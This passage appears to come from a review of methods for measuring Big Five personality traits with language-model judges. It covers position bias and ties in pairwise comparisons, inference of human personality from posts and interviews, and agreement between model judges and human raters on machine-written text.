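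The drawback of comparing texts is that it doesn't measure a trait's absolute level. Adding 5 to every Bradley-Terry score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers have to choose the zero point arbitrarily. Three rude replies can get the same agreeableness scores as three kind ones if each set is compared only within itself. A researcher who needs the level can add texts that people have already rated and see where the new texts fall among them.

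### Position bias

Judges often favour a text because of its place in the prompt. In Anand's trial, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when it came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so it can change a ranking. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two texts are close in quality. If the same holds for traits, position bias will distort results most when a researcher is looking for a slight change in personality.

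The remedy is to ask about every pair in both orders. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a position term, *b*, to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of choosing *i* = z_i − z_j + b if *i* comes first
log-odds of choosing *i* = z_i − z_j − b if *i* comes second

Suppose a judge chooses reply A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is the difference in the trait, and half the gap between them, 0.49, is the position bias. Without the bias, the judge would choose A about 71% of the time. If the two replies were equal, it would choose the first about 62% of the time.

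Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that comparing the texts in only one order can't separate the two effects. The 80% could come from a large difference in the trait, or from a small difference combined with a strong preference for the first position.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) uses a simpler method, averaging the judge's probabilities from both orders before fitting the model. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) combines scoring and comparison by having the judge read both replies and score each one, then averaging the score differences from the two orders. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues instead showed each pair once, in a random order. This stops the bias from consistently favouring one kind of assistant, but any single verdict may still depend on position. Only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit of judge-based comparisons controlled the order.

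Scoring texts one at a time does not completely avoid position bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges choose scores more often when they appear at certain positions in the rubric's list of options. Correcting for position does not make a judge agree with people, so Cai and colleagues first remove the position effect, then adjust the ranking using a separate set of human comparisons.

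### Ties

Two texts may show a trait equally, but model judges rarely choose a tie. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues tested this with 175 pairs of their booking dialogues. For each pair, two people and both model judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5 mini, chose either the assistant that the user would find more satisfying or a tie. People chose a tie in 22% of their ratings, Gemma 4 in 0.6% of the pairs and GPT-5 mini in 7.4%.

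People agreed with the judges in 59.0% of ratings and with each other in 47.4%. Excluding ties raised these figures to 76.3% and 65.1%. The higher figures apply only to pairs in which people saw a winner, and removing the closest cases raises agreement for much the same reason as choosing extreme pairs does.

The question was about satisfaction, so the 22% doesn't estimate how often people would see two texts as equally extraverted. The judges' tendency to avoid ties is more likely to carry over to traits, because it also appears with other questions. Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs of replies that followed formatting instructions equally well, and the judges rated only 2.4% to 7.3% of the pairs as ties. When the judges scored each reply separately, 85% to 93% of the pairs got identical scores.

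Removing the tie option makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a judge chooses A in 60% of runs. It may prefer A in 60% and B in 40%, or it may find no difference in 80%, choose A in half of those, and prefer A in the remaining 20%. Zhang and colleagues show that forced choices can't distinguish between these cases. Their model therefore includes a tie as a third outcome, with a separate parameter for how alike the texts appear.

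### Trait comparisons in *FATE-5*

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) measured personality directly by comparing pairs of texts. FATE-5 is a method for giving a model a chosen level of each Big Five trait, from 0 to 100. A small network converts the five numbers into a learned prefix for the model's input, and a second stage of training makes the conversation more natural.

To test it, Cho and colleagues had two agents talk for ten turns, each with its own random profile. There were ten topics, two for each trait, such as making friends for extraversion or a stressful deadline for neuroticism. The evaluator chose which agent showed more of the trait linked to the topic. Its choice counted as correct if that agent had the higher target for that trait, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

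The researchers generated 100 dialogues for each of five methods on each of three models. The judges were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the results below are averages over all three. For the human check, 59 online workers judged 50 of the Llama dialogues, ten per method, and gave 984 ratings. They read a description such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic" instead of the trait's name. They answered "I don't know" 5.2% of the time, and the researchers left those answers out.

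| Method | Judges, Llama 3 8B | Judges, Gemma 2 9B | Judges, OLMo 2 13B | People, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with target scores | 63.7% | 65.3% | 51.3% | 73.3% |
| Steering | 77.3% | 74.3% | 80.3% | 78.5% |
| PsychAdapter (trained vectors added inside the model) | 77.0% | 78.7% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| DPG (generated changes to the model's weights) | 66.7% | 63.0% | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| FATE-5 | 75.3% | 76.3% | 72.7% | 78.7% |

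On the Llama dialogues, the five methods average 72.0% for the judges and 74.3% for people. Both put steering and FATE-5 well above DPG. Prompting came last for the judges but third for people, and PsychAdapter came second for the judges but fourth for people. These differences may be due to chance, because the human figures come from only ten dialogues per method, so one misleading dialogue can move a result by up to ten points.

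Individual workers agreed only moderately about the traits, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, corrects for chance) of .49. Pooled over about 20 ratings per dialogue, their judgments had a reliability of .90. Cho and colleagues do not report how often the judges and the workers chose the same agent in the same dialogue. They report a correlation only for naturalness, where it was .84.

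Accuracy also depends on how far apart the two targets are. If the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 19% of pairs would differ by less than 10 points, and even an excellent reader would often get those wrong. Other errors could occur because an agent failed to express its profile. The agents also influence each other. For example, a hostile partner can make a patient speaker sound irritable. Cho and colleagues do not say whether they swapped the speakers' labels to control for position bias.

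The naturalness ratings used a scale instead of a choice between two texts, and the judges were more severe than the humans, a problem that comparisons avoid. On a range of 0 to 100, the judges' averages for the Llama dialogues were 18 to 39 points below the human averages, depending on the method.

### Choosing a format

Pairwise comparison suits a researcher who wants to know which of several methods produces the most extraverted text, but it is not always better than scoring. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models assess fear in survey answers about immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Comparisons produced better measurements than plain scores, which bunched around a few numbers, but probability-weighted scores did at least as well as comparisons. With five worked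 examples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B's weighted scores for negativity had a rank correlation of .92 with the human scale, against .87 for its comparisons, even though the human scale came from comparisons and might have favoured the pairwise format. Weighted scores are therefore a cheaper choice for hundreds of texts when the provider reveals token probabilities.

A researcher can measure change by pairing replies to the same prompt from before and after an intervention. Pairing removes differences between prompts and can reveal a small shift that whole-number scores miss. Comparison may also help with traits that show mainly as an absence. In Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' study, judges rarely listed introversion among a user's three most visible traits, although introverted users wrote only seven or eight words per turn, fewer than most others. The contrast would be clearer if the judge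 compared a quiet user with a talkative one.

A win rate measures how consistent a change is, not how large. If steering adds one friendly phrase to every reply, the steered version could win nearly every comparison for agreeableness even though readers would barely notice the difference. Reporting the average change in score alongside the win rate helps distinguish this from a large change in personality.

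Claims about the level of a trait, such as "this model is highly agreeable", require either scoring texts individually or comparing them with texts whose level is known. In both cases the level has to come from human ratings, because one judge may give a 4 out of 5 to a text that another judge gives a 3.

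## Inferring people's Big Five traits from posts, essays and conversations

Researchers have often tested language models on text by people who also completed a Big Five questionnaire, asking the model to score each trait and correlating its scores with the people's self-reports. Most of these tests are zero-shot, meaning the model gets instructions but no scored examples or training for the task. The correlations range from about zero to .64, and much of the variation seems to come from what people wrote or talked about rather than which model did the scoring.

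### The first results

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 adult Facebook users who had answered a 100-item personality questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. The models received each user's latest 200 updates in batches of 20, with a short prompt that asked for Big Five scores from 1 to 5. Averaged over the batches and three runs, these scores correlated with the users' self-reports at .29 on average. GPT-4's correlations ranged from .26 for conscientiousness to .33 for openness, and GPT-3.5's from .22 to .30, but the differences between traits and between models were not statistically significant.

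These figures are higher than the correlations of .08 to .22 that Connelly and Ones report between self-ratings and strangers' ratings. They are slightly lower than the average of .37 for an earlier system trained on Facebook text to infer personality.

Facebook friends of 68 of the users also rated them on a ten-item questionnaire. Friends' ratings correlated .30 with self-reports on average and .28 with GPT-4's scores. Peters and Matz conclude that the models do about as well as human observers, but with 68 people a correlation of .30 has a 95% interval from about .07 to .50, so the study could have missed a large difference in either direction. For conscientiousness, the models agreed with the friends more than either agreed with the users, which suggests that models and people rely on some of the same cues even when those cues don't match how the users see themselves.

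Friends know more about a person than their posts show, so a closer comparison gives human raters the same texts as the model. *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) did this with 155 Czech speakers, who each wrote a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. GPT-3.5 and two trained raters scored every letter, and someone close to each writer completed a questionnaire about them. Neither the model nor the raters did well. GPT-3.5's scores had a significant correlation above .2 with self-report for only three combinations of trait and letter type: extraversion in the apologies, agreeableness in the complaints and conscientiousness in the holiday letters.

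GPT-3.5's scores were usually closer to the self-reports than the raters' scores were. For extraversion, on a scale from 0 to 4, its root mean square error was 1.26 with the best prompt, compared with 1.42 and 1.30 for the raters. But this measure favors scores that vary little, and GPT-3.5's varied less than the raters' did. Giving every author the average self-reported score, without reading the texts, would have produced an error of 1.03 for extraversion and would have beaten the model on the other four traits too. Even the person close to the author did better than this baseline only on extraversion.

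In the third early test, *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) gave GPT-4o 2,347 stream-of-consciousness essays by psychology students and the tweets of 294 Twitter users. The small open models tested by Di Cursi and colleagues did poorly with yes-or-no answers on essays from the same collection. On the essays, GPT-4o's best correlations were between .25 and .29. Two reviews of older text-analysis methods report average correlations of .26 to .30 and .29 to .40, so GPT-4o roughly matched the lower end without any training for the task. On the tweets, its correlations were moderate for neuroticism and conscientiousness, lower for the other traits and in some cases negative for openness.

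Piastra and Catellani also had GPT-4o state its confidence in each score. Its confidence was higher when the trait score was higher, but not when the score was more accurate. It also stayed fairly high when the model had only a few tweets to judge from and its scores were close to useless. Researchers therefore can't use a judge's stated confidence to decide which texts are too short to score.

### How often a judge puts two people in the right order

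Suppose a researcher picks two people at random, and the judge scores one of them as more extraverted. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the self-reports put the two in the same order is:

share of pairs in the right order = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

Here *r* is the correlation and arcsin is in radians. For *r* = .3, arcsin(*r*) is .305. Dividing by π gives .097, so the judge orders about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The textbook example in the first section gives a higher figure, 65%, because it treats everyone as simply high or low.

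Many randomly chosen pairs of people are nearly tied, so no judge could order them reliably. The last column below shows an easier case, in which one person is one standard deviation above average in self-reported extraversion and the other is one standard deviation below.

| Correlation with self-report | Two random people | Two people far apart |
|---|---|---|
| .1 | 53% | 56% |
| .2 | 56% | 61% |
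| .3 | 60% | 67% |
| .4 | 63% | 73% |
| .7 | 75% | 92% |

With a correlation of .3 or .4, the judge gets more than a third of random pairs wrong, and more than a quarter of the easy ones. That is far too many errors for decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire. Comparing the averages of large groups is more realistic because individual errors partly cancel out, but it still takes many more people than a perfect measure of self-reported extraversion would. The number needed to detect a given difference grows with 1 ÷ *r*², so it takes about 11 times as many people at a correlation of .3 and about six times as many at .4.

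### Newer models did not settle the matter

Later studies used stronger models and got both better and worse results. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro score two years of Facebook activity by 1,214 Italians. They ran each prompt ten times, averaged over runs, models and years, and controlled for age and sex. The correlations with self-report ranged from only .13 for neuroticism to .23 for extraversion. The higher figures in the abstract, .18 to .31, are corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaire.

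The two models agreed with each other far more than with the users. The correlation between the models' scores ranged from .58 for neuroticism to .83 for extraversion. The models evidently picked up much the same signals in the posts, but those signals were only loosely related to how the users described themselves.

Interviews produced the weakest results. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts of 518 interviews averaging almost 3,000 words. Its highest correlation was .16, for conscientiousness, and its correlation for extraversion was −.09. Three other models tested on the same collection never exceeded .27, as the second section described.

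Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Seven commercial models scored transcripts from two samples, one of people saying whatever came into their heads and one of people keeping short daily video diaries. The scores' agreement with self-reports equalled or exceeded several established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between self-reports and other people's ratings. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which is useful evidence because it does not depend only on the personality questionnaire.

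Press coverage can make the comparison with friends and family sound more direct than it was. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell what kind of person you are* reports more than 160 participants and says the models' scores were often closer to self-reports than ratings from friends or family were. It later acknowledges that the study did not test the models against friends or family. Those ratings come from other studies of different people, so the result shows that the models reached a level typical of close observers, not that they would describe a particular person better than that person's own friends or family would.

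### How much people write and what they reveal

More text helps up to a point. In Peters and Matz, a single batch of 20 updates, about 340 words, captured a good share of what the models could infer, and most correlations came close to their maximum well before 200 updates. When Piastra and Catellani removed tweets, the correlations for all five traits fell towards zero. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* varied the length of the interviews given to GPT-4o mini. Most correlations were below .06 with 100 tokens, but they reached .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness with 1,000. The full transcripts brought no further gain.

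A text's subject seems to matter more than its length. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) provides the best evidence because it randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation. Each of 566 Americans exchanged 15 messages with a chatbot running on GPT-4. It was instructed to find out the user's Big Five traits without revealing that aim, to get to know the user, or to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then scored the transcript, and the users completed a 60-item questionnaire.

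| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation | Range across traits |
|---|---|---|
| Find out the user's traits | .44 | .25 to .64 |
| Get to know the user | .22 | .07 to .37 |
| Be a helpful assistant | .12 | .00 to .21 |

The model, the questionnaire and the number of messages were the same in all three conditions, so the difference comes from the chatbot's questions. Results did not differ significantly between the half of users told to have a natural conversation and the half told to use the chatbot as they liked. Users also did not find the probing version systematically less natural or pleasant than the version that was just getting to know them.

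In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each participant, four for each trait, and a separate call scored all the transcripts together. The correlations were .38 to .58, but with only 33 participants, the 95% interval around a correlation of .46 runs from about .14 to .69. Some of the questions were also close to questionnaire items. One asked whether, after a long day, the person would rather be alone or call a friend. Someone who answers "alone, always" has nearly reported their own extraversion, which leaves the model little to infer. High correlations from such conversations show that a model can conduct and score an informal questionnaire, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect traits in text on other subjects.

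Written assessments show the same effect. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) found that writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones, because people's answers to them contained more information about that trait. This is the first step in Funder's model, in which the person does something relevant to the trait.

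The table below puts the studies with complete trait-by-trait figures side by side. All the judges are zero-shot.

| Study | Text and people | Items in questionnaire | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz (GPT-4) | Facebook, 1,000 | 100 | .33 | .26 | .32 | .32 | .29 |
| Marengo and colleagues (two models) | Facebook, 1,214 | 10 | .20 | .17 | .23 | .14 | .13 |
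| Zhu and colleagues (GPT-5 mini) | Interviews, 518 | 10 | −.03 | .16 | −.09 | .07 | −.03 |
| Matšenas and colleagues (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Guided chats, 33 | 50 | .46 | .42 | .58 | .38 | .44 |

In the interviews, people spoke at length about their lives, yet GPT-5 mini's scores were barely related to their self-reports. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the format may be partly responsible, since their interviewers asked set questions while the participants in Wright and colleagues' study spoke more freely. Many of the questions concerned a specific hardship, such as a frightening incident at work, so the answers may reveal more about the event than about the speaker's personality.

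The scoring also differed. Wright and colleagues combined several models that answered personality questions as the speaker would, whereas GPT-5 mini scored each trait directly. In an earlier study of interviews, Zhu and Coifman (2025) found that models were more accurate when asked for questionnaire answers first. But the difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because item-by-item scoring still produced weak correlations in the larger collection.

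### The questionnaire and the number of judges

A short questionnaire limits how high the correlation can go. The Italian users answered two items per trait. Reliability is often estimated by internal consistency, which is based on how well the items for one trait agree. For these users it ranged from .32 for agreeableness to .70 for extraversion. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the trait's internal consistency, as in the first section, raises agreeableness from .14 to .24 and the average over the five traits from .17 to .25. That closes more than half the gap with Peters and Matz, whose participants answered 20 items per trait.

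The correction may be too large, though. Two items that cover different sides of a trait will not agree closely even if people answer both consistently, and Marengo and colleagues point out that low internal consistency is normal for this questionnaire. The interview results remain weak even after the correction, which raises GPT-5 mini's .16 for conscientiousness only to .19.

Averaging repeated runs could improve Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on the Italian data only slightly, because its single runs already had reliabilities of .90 to .98. It could improve GPT-4o's scores more, since their reliabilities were .64 to .89. For extraversion, each model achieved a correlation of .18 with the latest year alone, and combining both models and both years raised it to .23. Wright and colleagues also got their best agreement with self-report by averaging over models.

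The possible gain depends on how strongly the judges' scores correlate with each other. If each judge correlates *r* with self-report and ρ with every other judge, the average of an unlimited number of judges correlates:

limit = *r* ÷ √ρ

For extraversion in the Italian data, each model's two-year average correlated about .215 with self-report, and the models correlated .83 with each other. Averaging more models like these could therefore raise the correlation with self-report to at most .24, which the two models together had almost reached. The models agreed less on neuroticism, where the limit is .16 and the two together reached .13.

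### Does a judge need training?

Researchers disagree about whether language models need fine-tuning to judge personality traits. Fine-tuning here means further training on texts paired with their authors' trait scores. Chawota and colleagues scored a large sample of open-ended answers with several methods and found that agreement with self-report was lowest for zero-shot models and highest for fine-tuned models. Wright and colleagues, however, report that zero-shot models perform at least as well as machine learning systems built for the purpose.

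The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Wright and colleagues compared their results with benchmarks from earlier research, which used other texts, other people and mostly older technology. Chawota and colleagues applied every method to the same answers, which is a better test of whether training improves a judge. They also found some evidence of validity for all the methods, including the zero-shot one. It is reasonable to conclude that a current model can be useful without training, and that a researcher with enough labelled text can probably improve it.

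It is hard to say how much fine-tuning would improve accuracy, because the most striking results are also the least reliable. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice on 80% of their interviews and tested it on the remaining 104 or so. The correlations were .69 and .72 for conscientiousness, .63 both times for agreeableness, and .42 and .40 for neuroticism. The correlation for extraversion was .39 in one run and .17 in the other, and the correlation for openness was slightly negative in both.

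A correlation of .72 with a two-item measure is suspiciously high. Corrected for the questionnaire's unreliability, it would be about .86, whereas Connelly and Ones put the correlation between self-ratings and a family member's ratings of conscientiousness at .42. This may be because the interviews came from five separate studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. The questions differed between the studies, so a model could tell from a transcript which group the speaker belonged to. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, the model could score well by predicting the group's average for each speaker.

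Two other results fit this explanation. The fine-tuned model did best on conscientiousness and agreeableness, not on extraversion, the trait that strangers usually see most easily. A much simpler method, a regression on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), reached .58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 people but fell to .48 with all 414. A model that only has to tell five groups apart would need few examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the score dropped because they did not tune the regression's settings. Correlations within each group would show which explanation is right.

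*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. The researchers trained a network on embeddings of Reddit posts and compared it with zero-shot GPT-4o. The network's mean squared error was 31% lower. However, the 935,102 posts came from only 1,568 users, and the researchers treated every post as an independent sample, so posts by the same person could be in both the training and the test data. The network could then benefit from recognising a user's favourite subjects. Training also teaches a network the average score in the sample, which reduces squared error without ranking people more accurately, much as the blind guess did with the Czech letters.

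*From direct scoring to cue integration* (2026) describes the general risk that a model can learn patterns that correlate with personality scores without capturing why those patterns are relevant. Such a judge may fail on text from another source. A researcher who wants to use a fine-tuned judge on chatbot replies would have to retest it on them.

### Old public datasets

Some of the test data may have been in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination. Students wrote the essays between 1997 and 2004, and the essays and questionnaire scores have long been public. The Twitter dataset, from 2015, is also public. Training data drawn from much of the internet could have included both datasets.

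The correlations are too low for GPT-4o to have simply recalled the scores, which would have produced correlations near 1. But a small amount of recall could still distort results of this size. If a model recalled the right scores for one author in ten and had no skill with the rest, the correlation would be about .10.

Peters and colleagues recorded their conversations in February 2024 with a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the model can't have seen them in training. It still reached .44 when it probed for traits. The model can therefore infer traits without contamination, though contamination may have made the essay results somewhat too high. A researcher who wants to compare new judges would do better to collect new text than to reuse the essays.

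### Differences between groups of people

A judge can rank people equally well within two groups and still misjudge how the groups differ on average. In Peters and Matz, the women described themselves as slightly more agreeable than the men and clearly more neurotic. The test statistics imply gaps of about 0.15 and 0.43 standard deviations. GPT-4 rated the women about 0.9 standard deviations more agreeable, and its scores showed no significant gap in neuroticism. It also rated women higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, where self-reports did not differ significantly.

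The correlations with self-report were nevertheless similar for women and men, so GPT-4 ranked women by agreeableness about as well as it ranked men. If it compared a woman with a man, though, it would rate the woman as more agreeable far more often than their self-reports justify. Peters and Matz consider two causes, a stereotype learned from the training data and a real difference in how women and men express themselves online. Their data can't distinguish between the two, but an experiment could, by changing only the author's apparent gender in otherwise identical posts.

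Age had less consistent effects. GPT-3.5's openness and conscientiousness scores were further from self-reports for older users than for younger ones, but GPT-4's were not. Peters and colleagues tested for differences by gender, age, race, education and income in their chatbot conversations and found only a few significant ones. They call these results preliminary because the groups were small. Their participants were all in the US, and almost three quarters of the Italian sample were aged 18 to 25, so there is little evidence about older people or about most of the world's languages.

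### From human authors to text from models

These studies give researchers some reason to use language models to judge personality traits in machine-written text. They show that models can find evidence of personality in text they have never seen, without special training, and that they do this best when the text contains plenty of evidence, as is often the case when a model has been told to write as if anxious.

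The accuracy figures do not carry over to judging language models, however, because a model's self-report is a poor criterion. Another difference is that people choose what to post about, and that choice is informative. *LEX-EC* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind zero-shot personality judgments, gives an example of a model that classified a student's introduction correctly and justified its answer by listing what the student had written about. The user usually chooses the subject of a chatbot's reply, so a judge that relies on subject matter would rate a model as adventurous because someone asked it about mountaineering. Comparing replies to the same prompts removes most of this effect.

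A judge whose ratings correlate only .3 with people's self-reports could still be a good judge of trait expression. When Chawota and colleagues trained models to predict evaluations of written answers instead of the writers' self-reports, the correlations averaged .83. It is apparently much easier to determine how strongly a text expresses a trait than what its writer is like. Those models were trained for the task and judged human writing, so the result doesn't establish how well an untrained judge would do with a chatbot's replies.

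## Agreement with human raters on text written by models

When a language model writes the text, the best check on a trait judge is to compare its ratings with those of human readers. Published figures for agreement range from barely above chance to nearly perfect. Much of the difference comes from which texts the raters saw and how many ratings went into each score.

### Early evidence from stories

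*PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first studies to have people judge the personality of machine-written text. The researchers told GPT-4 to play characters who were high or low on each Big Five trait, covering all 32 combinations. Each character wrote a personal story of about 800 words without mentioning its traits. Five people then read one story per combination and rated its writer on every trait from 1 to 5.

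About 32% of GPT-4's stories and 97% of GPT-3.5's broke the rule by mentioning a trait outright. Jiang and colleagues excluded these stories from the human test because raters could have copied the answer from the text.

Individual raters identified the intended level of extraversion 68% of the time, but their accuracy was about 50% for the other four traits. Taking the majority vote of the five raters raised accuracy to 84% for extraversion and 69% for agreeableness. The abstract's claim that people reach an accuracy of up to 80% therefore describes the majority vote on the easiest trait. The 84% figure is based on only 32 stories, 27 of them judged correctly, and has a 95% interval from about 68% to 93%.

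The figures near 50% may understate how well single readers did, because a rating of 3 counted as neutral and so matched neither "high" nor "low". The raw ratings correlated with the characters' questionnaire scores at .64 for extraversion and between .22 and .33 for the four harder traits, so readers could detect the traits to some degree.

GPT-4 also judged the stories and got extraversion right 97% of the time. It got agreeableness right 68% of the time, about the same as the human majority. But Jiang and colleagues compared both with the intended trait level, not with each other, so GPT-4 and the human majority may have been wrong about different stories.

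A random half of the raters knew that an AI had written the stories, and they did worse. The correlation for extraversion fell from .64 to .42, and the one for openness was no longer significant, although agreeableness hardly changed. These raters also found the stories less personal, but about as readable and believable as the others did. Human perception therefore depends partly on what readers believe about the author, so it is not a fixed standard. Researchers should report what they told their raters, especially if users of the finished system will know that they are talking to an AI.

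### Ordinary replies from 25 models

Contreras provides the most demanding test, because nobody had told the models to express a trait. The 25 models, from 17 developers, each answered 20 everyday prompts five times. The prompts left room for traits to show. For example, when asked for restaurant recommendations, a bold model could give a firm opinion and a cautious one could list options.

Human raters and model judges rated the replies on the same five statements, one per trait. The statement for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked." Raters saw either the original statement or a reversed version, chosen at random, to offset any tendency to agree with everything. The human raters could tell from the wording that they were reading an AI's replies.

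The 151 raters each practised on two replies with feedback and then rated six more. This produced 906 ratings of 300 replies, or about three per reply. A panel of three judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rated all 2,500 replies, but no judge rated replies from its own provider's models. The ten models from those three providers therefore had two judges each.

The first column of numbers below shows the correlation between the judges' average scores for the 25 models and people's average scores. The second shows the reliability of the human averages, which is also the correlation expected between these raters' averages and those of a second group of the same size. The last column shows the correlations from the first after correcting for noise in the human ratings.

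| Trait | Judges and people | Reliability of human averages | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .63 | .62 | .80 |
| Responsiveness | .59 | .47 | .86 |
| Boldness | .55 | .50 | .78 |
| Verbosity | .53 | .31 | .95 |
| Deference | .25 | .31 | .45 |

The observed correlation for guardedness is .63. Correcting it with the formula in the first section gives .63 ÷ √.62 = .80, the agreement to expect if every model had unlimited human ratings. Even a perfect judge could be expected to reach only √.62, or .79, with the ratings that Contreras collected, so .63 is much closer to the maximum than it looks.

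The estimates are imprecise because there were only 25 models. The average of the five uncorrected correlations is .51, with a 95% interval from .28 to .66. The interval for guardedness runs from .18 to .84, and the one for deference from −.21 to .59. The corrected figures for verbosity and deference are the least certain because they rest on the least reliable human ratings.

Agreement is weakest on deference even after the correction, so noise in the human averages doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The judges also agreed poorly with one another on deference (see the second section), whereas their ratings of guardedness correlated .83 on average. If a user asks for help with a risky plan and the model helps without comment, one reader may see deference and another a model that had no objection, and they can't tell from the statement used in the study which reading is right.

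### Length and other surface features

As the first section noted, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, while people's correlated .44. Noise in the human ratings could account for most of this gap. Their reliability was only .31, so they could not be expected to correlate above about .56 with anything. Dividing .44 by this ceiling to correct for the noise gives .79, which is not far from the judges' .87. However, the 95% interval around .44 runs from .08 to .73, so a real difference is also possible.

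Even so, a correlation of .87 is a reason for caution. The statement was about whether the AI had provided more information than the user wanted, not how much it had written. A long reply to a complicated question may contain only what the user wanted. A judge that mostly responds to length would rate such replies wrongly, and asking it for several ratings would not help.

Length does not explain the agreement on responsiveness. When Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between judges and people fell only from .59 to .58. The judges were also much better at detecting caution than Contreras's count of phrases such as "I can't" and "consult a professional". Models that used these phrases more often tended to seem less guarded to people, with a correlation of −.42. The prompts rarely led to outright refusals, so the count probably picked up polite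 advice instead.

### Single replies and averages

Agreement was lower for individual replies. The judges' scores correlated .60 with the average human rating for guardedness and only .14 for deference. Under the previous section's formula for ordering two people, a judge with a correlation of .60 would order 70% of random pairs of replies the same way as the human raters. A judge with a correlation of .14 would do so for 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

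When Contreras averaged the same ratings by model, the correlations rose to .78 for guardedness and .38 for deference. Averaging reduces the noise from individual raters and partly cancels out the effects of individual prompts, such as a medical question that makes every model more careful.

The .78 is higher than the .63 in the table because it compares scores that people and judges gave to the same replies. In the table, the judges' averages cover all 100 replies from each model, whereas the human averages cover only 7 to 19. One unusually cautious reply among those few would raise the human average much more than the judges'. The table is therefore the better guide to whether a judge can describe a model's general behaviour, while the .78 better reflects how similarly judges and people read the same texts.

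The figures for the 300 shared replies probably overstate agreement in ordinary use. Contreras selected these replies so that low, middle and high scores from the judges were all well represented. The replies therefore vary more than a random sample would, which raises correlations.

### Near-perfect agreement on steered text

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of steering, reports a much higher figure. The researchers found directions inside a model for both ends of each Big Five trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. To check their judge, they took five questions for each of the ten directions and had the model answer each question at four steering strengths. One strength suppressed the trait, one left the model unchanged and two amplified it.

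Three experts with doctorates rated the resulting 200 replies from 1 to 5 without knowing the steering strength. Scores from GPT-4.1 mini, the study's main judge, correlated .91 with the experts' average rating, with correlations from .88 to .94 for individual directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlations also averaged .91. The judges' average score for each direction was also within a tenth of a point of the experts' average.

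Each of those correlations comes from only 20 replies, so the 95% interval around a value of .91 runs from about .78 to .96. That is still far above the results for single replies in Contreras. One likely reason is that steering spreads the replies out. If a judge's errors stay the same size while the spread of its scores becomes *u* times wider, the correlation changes as follows:

new correlation = *r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

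If a judge's scores correlate .5 with people's ratings on ordinary replies, and its scores for steered replies are three times as spread out, the correlation rises to 1.5 ÷ √3 = .87. At 3.8 times the spread, it reaches .91. The correlation rises because the texts differ more while the errors stay the same size, not because the judge has become more accurate.

Steering can produce differences this large. In a separate test on a scale from 0 to 100, it moved the average carelessness score from about 1 to 96. But it barely affected some other traits: the average for self-interest rose only from 5 to 21, and dependability scored about 93 at three of the four steering strengths. The judge's correlations with the experts were still .89 for self-interest and .88 for dependability. The spread of scores may therefore not fully explain the high correlations, although steering may have worked better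 in the human check, which used different questions.

The raters and questions probably also raised the agreement. Feng and colleagues built the questions from items in a Big Five questionnaire, so nearly every reply could show the relevant trait. The raters also knew personality psychology and used the same rubric as the judges. The raters must have agreed well with each other, because a correlation of .91 with their average implies that the average had a reliability of about .83 or more. In Contreras, groups of about three online raters had a reliability between .18 and .43 for a single reply.

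### What agreement on extreme pairs means

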